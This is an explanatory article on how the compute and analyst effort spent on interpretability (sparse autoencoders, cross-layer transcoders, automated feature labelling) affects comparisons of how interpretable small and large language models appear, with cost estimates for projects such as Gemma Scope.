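# How analyst effort and interpretation compute affect comparisons of interpretability across model sizes

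## What does effort have to do with how interpretable a model looks?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Training sets a network's parameters, often billions of them, without recording what each one is for, so researchers study the trained network, called the *subject model*, to try to work out what its parts do. *Interpretation effort* is the compute and human time they use to do this. The compute is used to train analysis tools, trace how parts interact and write labels. The human time, counted in *analyst hours*, is used to read, label and test explanations. How understandable a model looks depends on this effort as well as on the model, which complicates any comparison between a small model and a large one.

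Researchers have disagreed for years about whether networks become harder or easier to understand as they grow. Around 2017 Chris Olah, who now works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, drew a diagram for a talk showing that models get harder to understand as they get stronger, and then easier again. He later gave examples from image classifiers in a comment on a forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* A model with no hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah added that none of this was rigorous or systematic. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the pattern holds for language models, because one-layer transformers (the network design behind language models) are easier to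 interpret than large ones.

Work from 2026 splits the same way. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, predicts that manual analysis of single components will become infeasible in models of 70 billion parameters or more, where components can combine in many more ways. By contrast, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that their models became easier to understand on four measures as training compute increased by three orders of magnitude. They tested models they had developed themselves with a built-in layer of labelled concepts, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary models.

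Both answers depend on how much effort went into the measurements. InceptionV1, the clearest model on Olah's list, is also called GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out that the developers of feature visualisation, a method that synthesises images to excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible, tuned its settings mostly on GoogLeNet. Some of that model's clarity may therefore come from the tuning. Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 concepts and had an automatic annotator label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. What the survey calls "infeasible" depends on how much labour is available.

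### What there is to explain

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. In Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, each list has 3,584 entries. A *feature* is a concept that the subject model represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code.

Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually explain this with two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the strength of the feature is how far the activations extend along that direction. The second, *superposition*, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 directions at exact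 right angles, but for a great many more that are almost at right angles. Features that share the space this way interfere with one another slightly, which is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once. Neither hypothesis is settled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the claim that *all* concepts are directions is false for some models, and that superposition may turn out to be a useful fiction.

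If superposition is roughly right, the analyst needs a tool that finds more directions than there are dimensions. A *dictionary* is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a long list of directions. The commonest kind is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard version. Call the vector of activations $x$ and the number of items in the dictionary $F$. The encoder first computes how active each item is:

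$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so most items can stay switched off. The values $f_1, \dots, f_F$ are the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active items, each in proportion to its activity:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

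Training adjusts all the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises activity. The second term includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching the directions to match, without making the code any sparser. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

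A *latent* is one item in a dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", which can be confusing because a latent may not capture a concept that the subject model uses. The *expansion factor* is the number of latents divided by the width of the activations, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9b has an expansion factor of about 4.6. *Reconstruction error* is the share of the activations' variation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and *explained variance* is one minus that share. A *transcoder* is a dictionary that predicts the output of a part of the network from that part's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) reads one layer and predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) in that layer and all later ones.

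### Three stages, three bills

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. If a description fails validation, the analyst returns to the start.

Decomposing a model's activations takes compute, both to collect them by running the model over a large body of text and to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. According to Templeton and colleagues, if the width of the activations and the other settings are fixed, the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. That covers only one place in the network, and a transformer has many layers.

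The next stage, describing, starts from a long list of unlabeled latents. For each one, an analyst collects passages that activate it strongly, looks for what they have in common and writes a label. In *automated interpretability*, language models write the labels and score them, for instance by trying to predict from the label alone which new passages will activate the latent. The amount of computation grows with the number of latents. *DECODE* (2026) used 20 activating examples per latent, three independently written labels and three scores per label, on a Gemma-2-9b dictionary of 16,384 latents. That works out to 49,152 labels and 147,456 scores.

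Labels are hypotheses, and the last stage traces what the latents do and tests whether the labels are correct. The basic method is causal intervention, which means changing the value of one latent, running the subject model again, and seeing what changes downstream. An *attribution graph* is a diagram showing which latents affected other latents and the output on one prompt. Every intervention typically needs its own run of the model, so Sharkey and colleagues warn that intervening on every latent of a large model can take a prohibitive amount of compute, though approximations based on gradients need less. They also attribute the field's limited validation to the time and mental labour it requires.

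Testing interpretability on people costs money. Zimmermann and colleagues showed paid participants images that strongly or weakly excite a unit of a vision model, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. They tested 84 units in each of nine models, with 30 people judging each unit. They estimate that covering all of the roughly seven thousand units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma-2-9b.

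### The score as a function of size and effort

We can write a reported interpretability score as S(N, E), where N is the size of the subject model and E is the interpretation effort. N can be measured in parameters or in *pretraining compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the model's main training run. Treating E as a single number is a simplification, because there is no fixed rate for converting analyst hours into FLOPs. For one subject model and one method, the plot of S against E is an *effort curve*, and the score it approaches as effort grows without limit is its *ceiling*.

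Now suppose one team publishes S(N₁, E₁) for a small model and another publishes S(N₂, E₂) for a large one. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Subject model | 100 units of effort | 1,000 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.85 |

If the first team spent 100 units and the second 1,000, the literature contains 0.80 and 0.85, and a reader concludes that larger models are slightly easier to understand. At 100 units each, the larger model scores 0.20 lower. The published difference is the sum of two changes:

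S(N₂, E₂) − S(N₁, E₁) = [S(N₂, E₂) − S(N₂, E₁)] + [S(N₂, E₁) − S(N₁, E₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from extra effort on the large model, here +0.25. The second is the effect of size at equal effort, here −0.20. Neither can be calculated from the two published scores, because both contain S(N₂, E₁), which nobody measured. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher must either hold E equal or estimate the effort curve and read the missing value from it. Even then, the effect of size may vary with effort. At 1,000 units, the gap between the two invented models is only 0.01, because the small one was already close to its ceiling at 100.

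Real scores also depend on choices that appear in neither N nor E. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four parts of the automated labelling procedure: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations, and the phrasing. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of dictionary did, on both subject models and all four metrics. For the subject model with 160 million parameters, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in how well a language model could predict activations from the label alone, while dictionary type accounted for less than 7%. The study was designed to compare dictionaries, not model sizes. Still, two teams that report on two models will usually differ in several of these choices, and any of them could produce a gap of 0.05 between the teams'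 scores.

### Two ways to be wrong

Too little effort makes a large model look opaque. If a larger model represents more features, a dictionary of the same length will miss more of them, starting with rare concepts (Templeton and colleagues found on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries). The gaps show up as reconstruction error or as latents that mix several concepts, and are easy to mistake for disorder in the model. Large models have also received the least effort. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observed that most mechanistic work covered small or toy models while the leading models grew much faster. The survey from 2026 still describes the detailed literature as mostly about small and mid-sized models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also expresses the belief that networks can be fully reverse-engineered, with effort comparable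 to that of understanding biological ones. Anyone who shares that belief will read a low score on a large model as a sign that the analysis needs more effort.

Zimmermann and colleagues faced a version of this objection. They studied nine vision models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters and found that the larger ones were no easier to interpret. A critic could say that those models may already be interpretable and that nobody has found the right method. The researchers grant that this is possible in theory, but reply that they used the two best and most widely used methods available and saw no gain from scale with either. Their reply is reasonable, since one of the methods shows people natural images, and the tuning on GoogLeNet cannot explain the flat result for that method. But they tested only two methods at one level of effort, so we don't know how interpretable each model could look with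 better methods or more effort.

Too much searching makes a model look understood when it is not. An analyst who tries enough labels, prompts and candidate circuits will find some that fit by luck. Sharkey and colleagues describe how a dictionary made ever larger and sparser has, in the limit, one latent per data point, so it copies the activations like a lookup table and explains nothing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even among networks small enough to search exhaustively, almost none had exactly one valid explanation.

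These errors push in opposite directions, so knowing that one model received more effort isn't enough to tell which way the comparison is biased. The same analysis can contain both errors if it has too few latents to capture the rare features and so many attempts at each label that some succeed by chance.

### Equal in what sense?

"Equal effort" can mean that both models get the same budget, or that the budget grows in step with the model. In the invented table, the first definition leads to a comparison of 0.80 with 0.60. Under the second, the model with ten times the parameters gets ten times the effort, and the comparison is 0.80 with 0.85. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first shows how a team of fixed size fares as models grow, while the second shows whether a team that grows with the models can keep up.

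How much effort is enough also depends on what the score is for. Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment used 84 units per model, which is equal absolute effort. That is enough to estimate how clear a typical unit is, since a random sample of 84 is about as informative for a large network as for a small one. But 84 units are only about 1.2% of GoogLeNet's (our calculation), and a smaller share of any network with more units, so they can't show how much of a network we understand. A commenter on the *Valley of Confused Abstractions* post made the related point that as models grow, the amount of capability people can explain might rise while the explained fraction falls.

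Madsen and colleagues used the same concept library at every model size. The module that holds it makes up about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million scale and about 4% in their model with 8 billion. Effort was therefore equal when measured in concepts, but it fell by a factor of about 22 relative to model size (calculated from those percentages). The scores still improved, which appears to be strong evidence that larger models of this kind are easier to understand, with two caveats. First, the smallest models were mostly concept module, and Madsen and colleagues say that the fixed library left them using their parameters poorly, so their low scores may partly reflect a module too big for them. Second, one of the four measures, how well a concept's internal direction matches words related to its label, improved mainly with the number of training tokens. Because the training text carries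 concept labels, more tokens also meant more labelled text, which is a form of effort.

For ordinary models, it is uncertain how the compute needed for interpretation grows with model size. A dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it was unclear whether the compute needed for dictionaries grows faster or more slowly than the compute needed for the model they describe, and that nobody had publicly tried to train dictionaries for every part of a model.

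## How does the compute for training dictionaries grow with model size?

Training a dictionary is ordinary neural network training, so we can count the operations it takes and compare them with the operations used to train the subject model. This partly answers a question that Sharkey and colleagues left open in 2025, whether dictionaries take more or less compute relative to the subject model as models grow. The rest of the answer depends on how many latents a larger model needs, which researchers have barely measured.

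### One dictionary

Take a sparse autoencoder with $n$ latents that reads activations of width $d$. Its encoder has $n \times d$ weights and so does its decoder, which makes about $2nd$ in all. Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so this forward pass costs about $4nd$ FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and costs about twice as much, $8nd$. Over $T$ tokens the total is

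$$C_{\mathrm{SAE}} \approx 12\,d\,n\,T$$

Training a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma-2-9b, which has a width of 3,584, on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large open collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind, many of them this size. It reports that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds with 131,072 latents. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours (our calculation).

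The formula includes compute for every latent on every token, although only a few dozen or a few hundred latents are active at a time. Software that skips the inactive ones can reduce compute by up to a factor of six, but compute still grows in proportion to $d$, $n$ and $T$.

### One dictionary per layer

Pretraining takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, by the same count of forward and backward passes. A standard transformer with $L$ layers has about $12Ld^2$ parameters outside its vocabulary table, with $4d^2$ per layer in the attention block and $8d^2$ in the MLP block. Pretraining on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $72Ld^2D$ FLOPs.

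Now train one SAE on each layer with an expansion factor of $x$, so that $n = xd$. The whole set costs $12xLd^2T$, and dividing by the pretraining compute gives

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{SAEs}}}{C_{\mathrm{pretraining}}} \approx \frac{x}{6} \times \frac{T}{D}$$

Width and depth cancel out of the ratio of dictionary-training compute to pretraining compute. With an expansion factor of 16 and one dictionary token for every thousand pretraining tokens, training the set of dictionaries takes about 0.27% of pretraining compute, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. The absolute amount still grows in proportion to pretraining compute, so only a team whose available compute grows with the model can keep training the set as models get larger.

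*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, follows this pattern. Its dictionaries have an expansion factor of 16 on both Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of width 2,048, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of width 4,096. By our formula, training a full set on the same number of tokens takes 5.1 times as much compute for the larger model, which has 4.7 times as many parameters.

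Gemma Scope kept the number of latents the same instead. It offers dictionaries of 16,384 latents for every layer of both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, each trained on 4 billion tokens. That is an expansion factor of 7.1 on the smaller model and 4.6 on the larger. According to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the 2B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion. The share from our formula falls from about 0.24% to 0.04%. Anyone who compares the two models with these dictionaries has matched the latents and the tokens, but has put a sixth as much effort into the larger model relative to its pretraining compute. (Gemma 2's layers hold somewhat more than $12d^2$ parameters each, which lowers both shares by about a fifth.)

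"Size" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token, and its width is 2,048, the same as that of Qwen3-1.7B. Training dictionaries with 32,000 latents on every layer takes only 1.7 times as much compute for this model as for the 1.7B model, because it has 48 layers instead of 28. This compute follows the active parameters, as pretraining compute does. But a model can store far more in 30 billion parameters than in 1.7 billion, and its width doesn't reflect that difference. *Qwen-Scope* adds wider dictionaries for the mixture-of-experts models, with an expansion factor of 64, to capture finer-grained features. These take four times as much compute per token as the dictionaries with 32,000 latents.

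The formula also leaves out the compute for running the subject model to collect activations, which is about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. For a full set of dictionaries, this adds a fraction $2/x$ to the training compute, or one eighth at an expansion factor of 16. For a single dictionary near the end of a very large model, running the model takes most of the compute. It takes about $2L/x$ times as much as training the dictionary, or about five times as much for a model with 42 layers at the same expansion factor.

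Teams often save activations to disk and reuse them instead of running the model again. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 110 terabytes to store the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Disk space grows with width times depth, whereas the parameter count grows with width squared times depth, so storage becomes a smaller share of the cost in wider models.

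### Larger models need more latents, and more latents need more tokens

The constant share rests on two assumptions, that the same expansion factor is good enough at every model size and that dictionary tokens stay in proportion to pretraining tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran experiments relevant to both. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, GPT-4, and a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Their dictionaries keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly.

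"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained dictionaries of different sizes until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to $n$ times the number of tokens, so it grows as $n^{1.6}$ to $n^{1.65}$. Doubling the latents takes about three times as much compute, and ten times the latents takes 40 to 45 times as much.

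These exponents are rough. Gao and colleagues warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a few learning rates and the token count depends on the learning rate. They also point out that the trend must eventually break, because if tokens keep growing more slowly than latents, each latent will end up with almost no training signal. If tokens had to grow in proportion to latents, doubling the latents would take four times as much compute. Most of their runs used one layer late in the network. On GPT-2 small, dictionaries for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens, so training dictionaries for every layer probably takes more compute than the late-layer figures imply.

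What does the extra compute buy? Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error on GPT-4 as a function of $n$ and $k$. With $k = 32$ it reduces to approximately

$$\text{error} \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

By this formula, going from 131,072 latents to about a million lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.36 and takes 31 times the compute. The constant 0.20 in the formula is a lower limit on the error, however many latents are used. Gao and colleagues did not expect such a limit, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct any activations, but including it made the fits substantially better. They suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise.

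The exponent matters most for comparisons across sizes. To halve the part of the error above the floor, a dictionary for GPT-4 needs about 71 times as many latents and about 1,100 times the compute. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues report an exponent of about 0.26, which would mean 14 times the latents and 70 times the compute. This comparison is rough because the two exponents come from separate fits at different depths in very different networks. The GPT-4 series provides the controlled evidence. With $k$ fixed at 32, its larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse, so each increase in latents removed less of the error. This may also tell us something about the models themselves, but here it matters because it raises the compute needed. If the required number of latents grows faster than the width, the expansion factor rises, and so does the share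 in our formula.

Training also wastes compute on latents that stop activating during training, and the proportion of these dead latents grows with dictionary size. They take as much compute to train as live ones unless the software skips them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet. With their own methods, Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

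That dictionary had not converged after training on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues write that they lacked the compute to finish, and they left it out of the series they trained to convergence. So the largest dictionary on the largest subject model in the study stopped furthest from its best possible error.

### Dictionaries that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) adds a factor that depends on depth, because each latent has a separate set of decoder weights for its own layer and every later one. A latent in the first layer writes to all $L$ layers and a latent in the last layer writes to one, so the average is about $L/2$. Each latent then has about $d(1 + L/2)$ weights, compared with $2d$ in an SAE. At 6 FLOPs per weight per token, with $n$ now counting the latents in all layers together, the cost is

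$$C_{\mathrm{CLT}} \approx 6\,n\,d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)T$$

Per latent, this takes 7 times the compute of an SAE in a model with 26 layers and 11 times in a model with 42. If the expansion factor per layer and the token ratio are fixed, dictionary training compute as a share of pretraining compute now rises with depth.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute needed to train CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. We can check these two estimates against the formula, and the table shows them beside ours. We calculate pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, using the parameter and token counts from *Gemma 2*. This excludes the compute used to run the larger model whose predictions both models learned to imitate.

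| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Latents, all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| Dictionary tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| FLOPs, our formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| FLOPs, Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one H100 chip at 50% efficiency | 210 | 3,844 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.1 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ |
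| CLT as a share of pretraining | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The formula is within 3% of both estimates. Compute for training dictionaries rises by a factor of about 18 and pretraining compute by a factor of about 14, so at first glance interpretation takes slightly more compute relative to pretraining.

Ameisen and colleagues chose these settings to give a rough sense of the compute required. They did not match the two CLTs for quality, so 5 million latents may not describe the 9B model as well as 2 million describe the 2B model. The model's greater width and depth account for a factor of 2.4 in the 18-fold increase, and the choice of latents and tokens accounts for the remaining factor of 7.5. Both estimates use about 33 latents per layer for each dimension of width, so the expansion factor is roughly constant.

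Other choices for the 9B model give quite different results. We calculated all the figures below with the same formula, and they should be compared with the 2B model's share of 1.2%.

| Settings for the 9B model | Latents | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same latents and tokens as the 2B model | 2 million | 1 billion | 0.2% |
| Same expansion factor, tokens growing as $n^{0.6}$ | 5 million | 1.7 billion | 0.9% |
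| Settings of Ameisen and colleagues | 5 million | 3 billion | 1.6% |
| Same expansion factor, same ratio to pretraining tokens | 5 million | 4 billion | 2.1% |

The relative compute falls in two rows and rises in the other two. In the last row, the expansion factor and token ratio are the same as for the 2B model, so most of the rise comes from depth. But depth usually grows slowly. Gemma 2 27B has about ten times as many parameters as the 2B model but only 46 layers compared with 26, which raises the depth factor by 1.7.

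Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take more compute per latent than ordinary transcoders, which are trained one per layer, but they don't necessarily take more compute to provide the same understanding. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer latents in total to reach a given level of performance. It is unclear whether this advantage keeps up with the growth in compute per latent in much deeper models.

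### What developers have spent

Gemma Scope is the best-documented example. Its main release contains more than 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million latents in total, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, the release has over 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the project used over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and that it stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) gives the compute as about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for generating the larger model's predictions that Gemma 2 9B was trained on.

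These two percentages imply similar amounts of compute. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Our figure for Gemma 2 9B is 4.4 × 10²³, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²². We can also use $12dnT$ to add up the compute for every dictionary that Lieberum and colleagues list, which comes to 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs for one version of each. We multiply this by five, because 2,000 is about five times 400, and get 6.0 × 10²².

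The same sum can be split by subject model. This is our estimate, and it assumes five sparsity levels for every dictionary.

| Subject model | Dictionaries listed | Estimated dictionary compute | Share of the model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 189 | 1.4 × 10²² | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 265 | 4.5 × 10²² | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 0.09 × 10²² | 0.04% |

In Gemma Scope, training the dictionaries for the smallest model (2B) took nearly half as much compute as pretraining the model itself. For the largest model, the share was about a thousandth as large. Any study that uses Gemma Scope to test whether larger models are harder to interpret starts with this imbalance. Part of the 2B figure comes from a few very large dictionaries. The six types with about a million latents (three for each of the two smaller models) account for roughly 30% of the whole collection's compute.

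Google DeepMind's second collection covers model sizes more evenly than its first. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer gets dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents whatever the size of the model, so the expansion factor falls as the models widen. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and over a trillion dictionary parameters in total. It does not report the compute used.

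Only the two smallest Gemma 3 models got CLTs, which span all layers. The three larger ones got dictionaries that span just four layers, as we would expect from the depth factor. McDougall and colleagues explain that in a naive implementation, the operations for a dictionary across all layers grow with the square of the number of layers. Skipping inactive latents makes that growth roughly linear, but the number of stored parameters still grows with the square.

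Coverage also drops with model size in a smaller project from 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries for every layer of the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but for only nine of the 36 layers (0 to 8) of Qwen3-8B.

Measured chip-hours can differ greatly from the formula's predictions. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for one SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same expansion factor of 64 and the same training text. The second model is slightly smaller and has narrower activations, so the formula predicts less compute, yet its SAE took three times as many chip-hours. The first run used four chips for about 29 hours, and the second used eight for about 44. Chip-hours include time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other, so two teams that report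 equal chip-hours may have done very different amounts of training. At 116 hours each, dictionaries for all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B would take about 3,250 A100-hours (our calculation).

### Faster or slower than the model?

We can now put the question from Sharkey and colleagues more exactly. Suppose one SAE per layer, trained on a number of tokens that grows as $n^{0.6}$. The share of pretraining compute is then proportional to

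$$\frac{n^{1.6}}{d\,D}$$

Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, $d$ times $D$ rises by a factor of 6.2. Interpretation's share of compute therefore stays the same if the number of latents per layer rises by a factor of $6.2^{1/1.6}$, or about 3.1. The share rises if the 9B model needs more latents than that for an equally good description, and falls if it needs fewer. This assumes that a dictionary of a given size converges equally fast on both models. Gao and colleagues' exponents don't establish this, because they describe what happens when a dictionary grows on one model.

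The threshold also depends on how long the developer trained the model. Google trained the 9B model on four times as many tokens as the 2B model. If both had been trained on the same number, the threshold would be only 1.3 times as many latents, and even a constant expansion factor would exceed it. Training a model for longer reduces the compute for interpretation relative to the compute for training the model, even if the dictionaries are the same.

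The answer depends on how fast the number of latents needed for equal quality grows with model size, which nobody has published. Gao and colleagues came closest with their GPT-4 series, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width or its pretraining tokens, so outsiders can't calculate the dictionaries' compute relative to pretraining. The newer open collections don't provide this growth rate either, because their developers chose the dictionary sizes in advance. Gemma Scope 2 fixes the number of latents across model sizes, while *Qwen-Scope* fixes the expansion factor for its ordinary models. To measure the growth rate, someone would have to train dictionaries of several sizes to convergence on each model in an open family, then find the dictionary size at which each model reaches the same error. By the $n^{1.6}$ rule, the largest of those dictionaries would account for most of the compute.

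## What does it take to label features and trace circuits?

Training a dictionary produces a numbered list of directions. Before using the list to explain the model, someone has to work out what the latents respond to and which of them produced a particular output. The amount of work depends partly on the subject model, but also on the number of latents, the tracing method, and how much of the result anyone plans to read.

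### The price of a label

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) work out the price of automated labelling in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*. GPT-5.2 described each latent from the 40 passages that activated it most strongly, with the most active tokens highlighted.

A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, helped to score each description on *clarity*, *purity* and *responsiveness*. To test clarity, it used only the description to write new passages that should or should not activate the latent, and the researchers checked whether the latent behaved as predicted. Purity measures whether the description distinguishes real sentences that activate the latent strongly from those that activate it weakly. Responsiveness measures whether real sentences that fit the description reliably activate the latent.

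Writing a description used about 4,200 tokens, and scoring it used about 26,650, roughly six times as many. At OpenAI's list prices from January 2026, Chen and colleagues estimate the total at about $0.0235 per latent. The estimate excludes the compute used to run the subject model to find the passages.

At that price, labelling every latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) costs $10,011 for Gemma 2 2B and $12,321 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The smaller model costs more because its CLT has more latents, with 32,768 in each of 16 layers compared with 16,384 in each of 26 for Gemma. The people who trained the CLTs chose the number of latents per layer, so labelling cost is a poor measure of how much there is to explain in either model.

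Studying one prompt requires labels for, at most, the latents active on it. An average prompt in the study had 4,188 active latents in Llama and 5,190 in Gemma, which would cost $98 and $122 to label. These are upper limits, since a latent active on three tokens counts three times but needs only one label. Chen and colleagues suggest ranking the active latents by their estimated effect on the output and labelling only the top 100, which would cost at most $2.35 per prompt.

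The 2,000 prompts shared so many latents that about 4,000 labels were enough for Gemma and 4,400 for Llama, at roughly $100 per model. But all the prompts tested the same skill with different names and objects. One was "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", which the model should complete with "Arthur". More varied prompts would share fewer latents, so labeling would cost more.

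Part of the saving also comes from explaining less of each model's behavior. With the basic version of their ranking, the top 100 restored on average 34% of Llama's preference for the right name and 39% of Gemma's. Keeping 800 restored 76% and 90%, though the Gemma results varied widely between prompts. Labels further down the list were also less clear. On a second task, about documentation in Python code, average clarity fell from 0.73 to 0.63 for Llama and from 0.77 to 0.62 for Gemma when the number kept per prompt rose from 50 to 100. So a team that can label more may report a lower average clarity score for the same model.

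We can extend the price to a much larger dictionary. The biggest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, has about 12 million live latents. Labelling and scoring them by machine at $0.0235 each would cost about $282,000. A person who spent one minute on each would need 200,000 hours, which is 100 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. That dictionary covers only one place in the model, so equally large dictionaries for every layer would multiply both figures by the number of layers. (All of this is our extrapolation. It assumes that latents from a production model take no more tokens to describe than latents from a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters.)

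Many latents probably take more than one minute to label. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers were more abstract and took more work to label than those near the input or output. They sometimes began with an automated label but generally trusted human labels more. Even human labels were often wrong. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each latent against every possible problem, and they found numerous mistakes in labels they had written from example passages alone. For instance, they had labeled one latent as detecting sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

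Labelling a dictionary's latents can cost far more than training the dictionary. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the Gemma 2 2B CLT in Ameisen and colleagues' cost estimates would take about $1,050 to train, and its 2 million latents would cost $47,000 to label. For the 9B model, training would cost about $19,000 and labelling about $118,000. The ratio of labelling cost to training cost falls from 45 to 6 because labelling cost grows only with the number of latents, while training compute also grows with width, depth and the number of training tokens.

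### The price of a useful label

Many latents have no recognisable meaning, so the price per latent understates the price per useful one. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the difference on Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. They showed a language model five short stretches of protein, four of which activated the latent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. This tests whether the latent follows a recognisable pattern without anyone having to describe it first.

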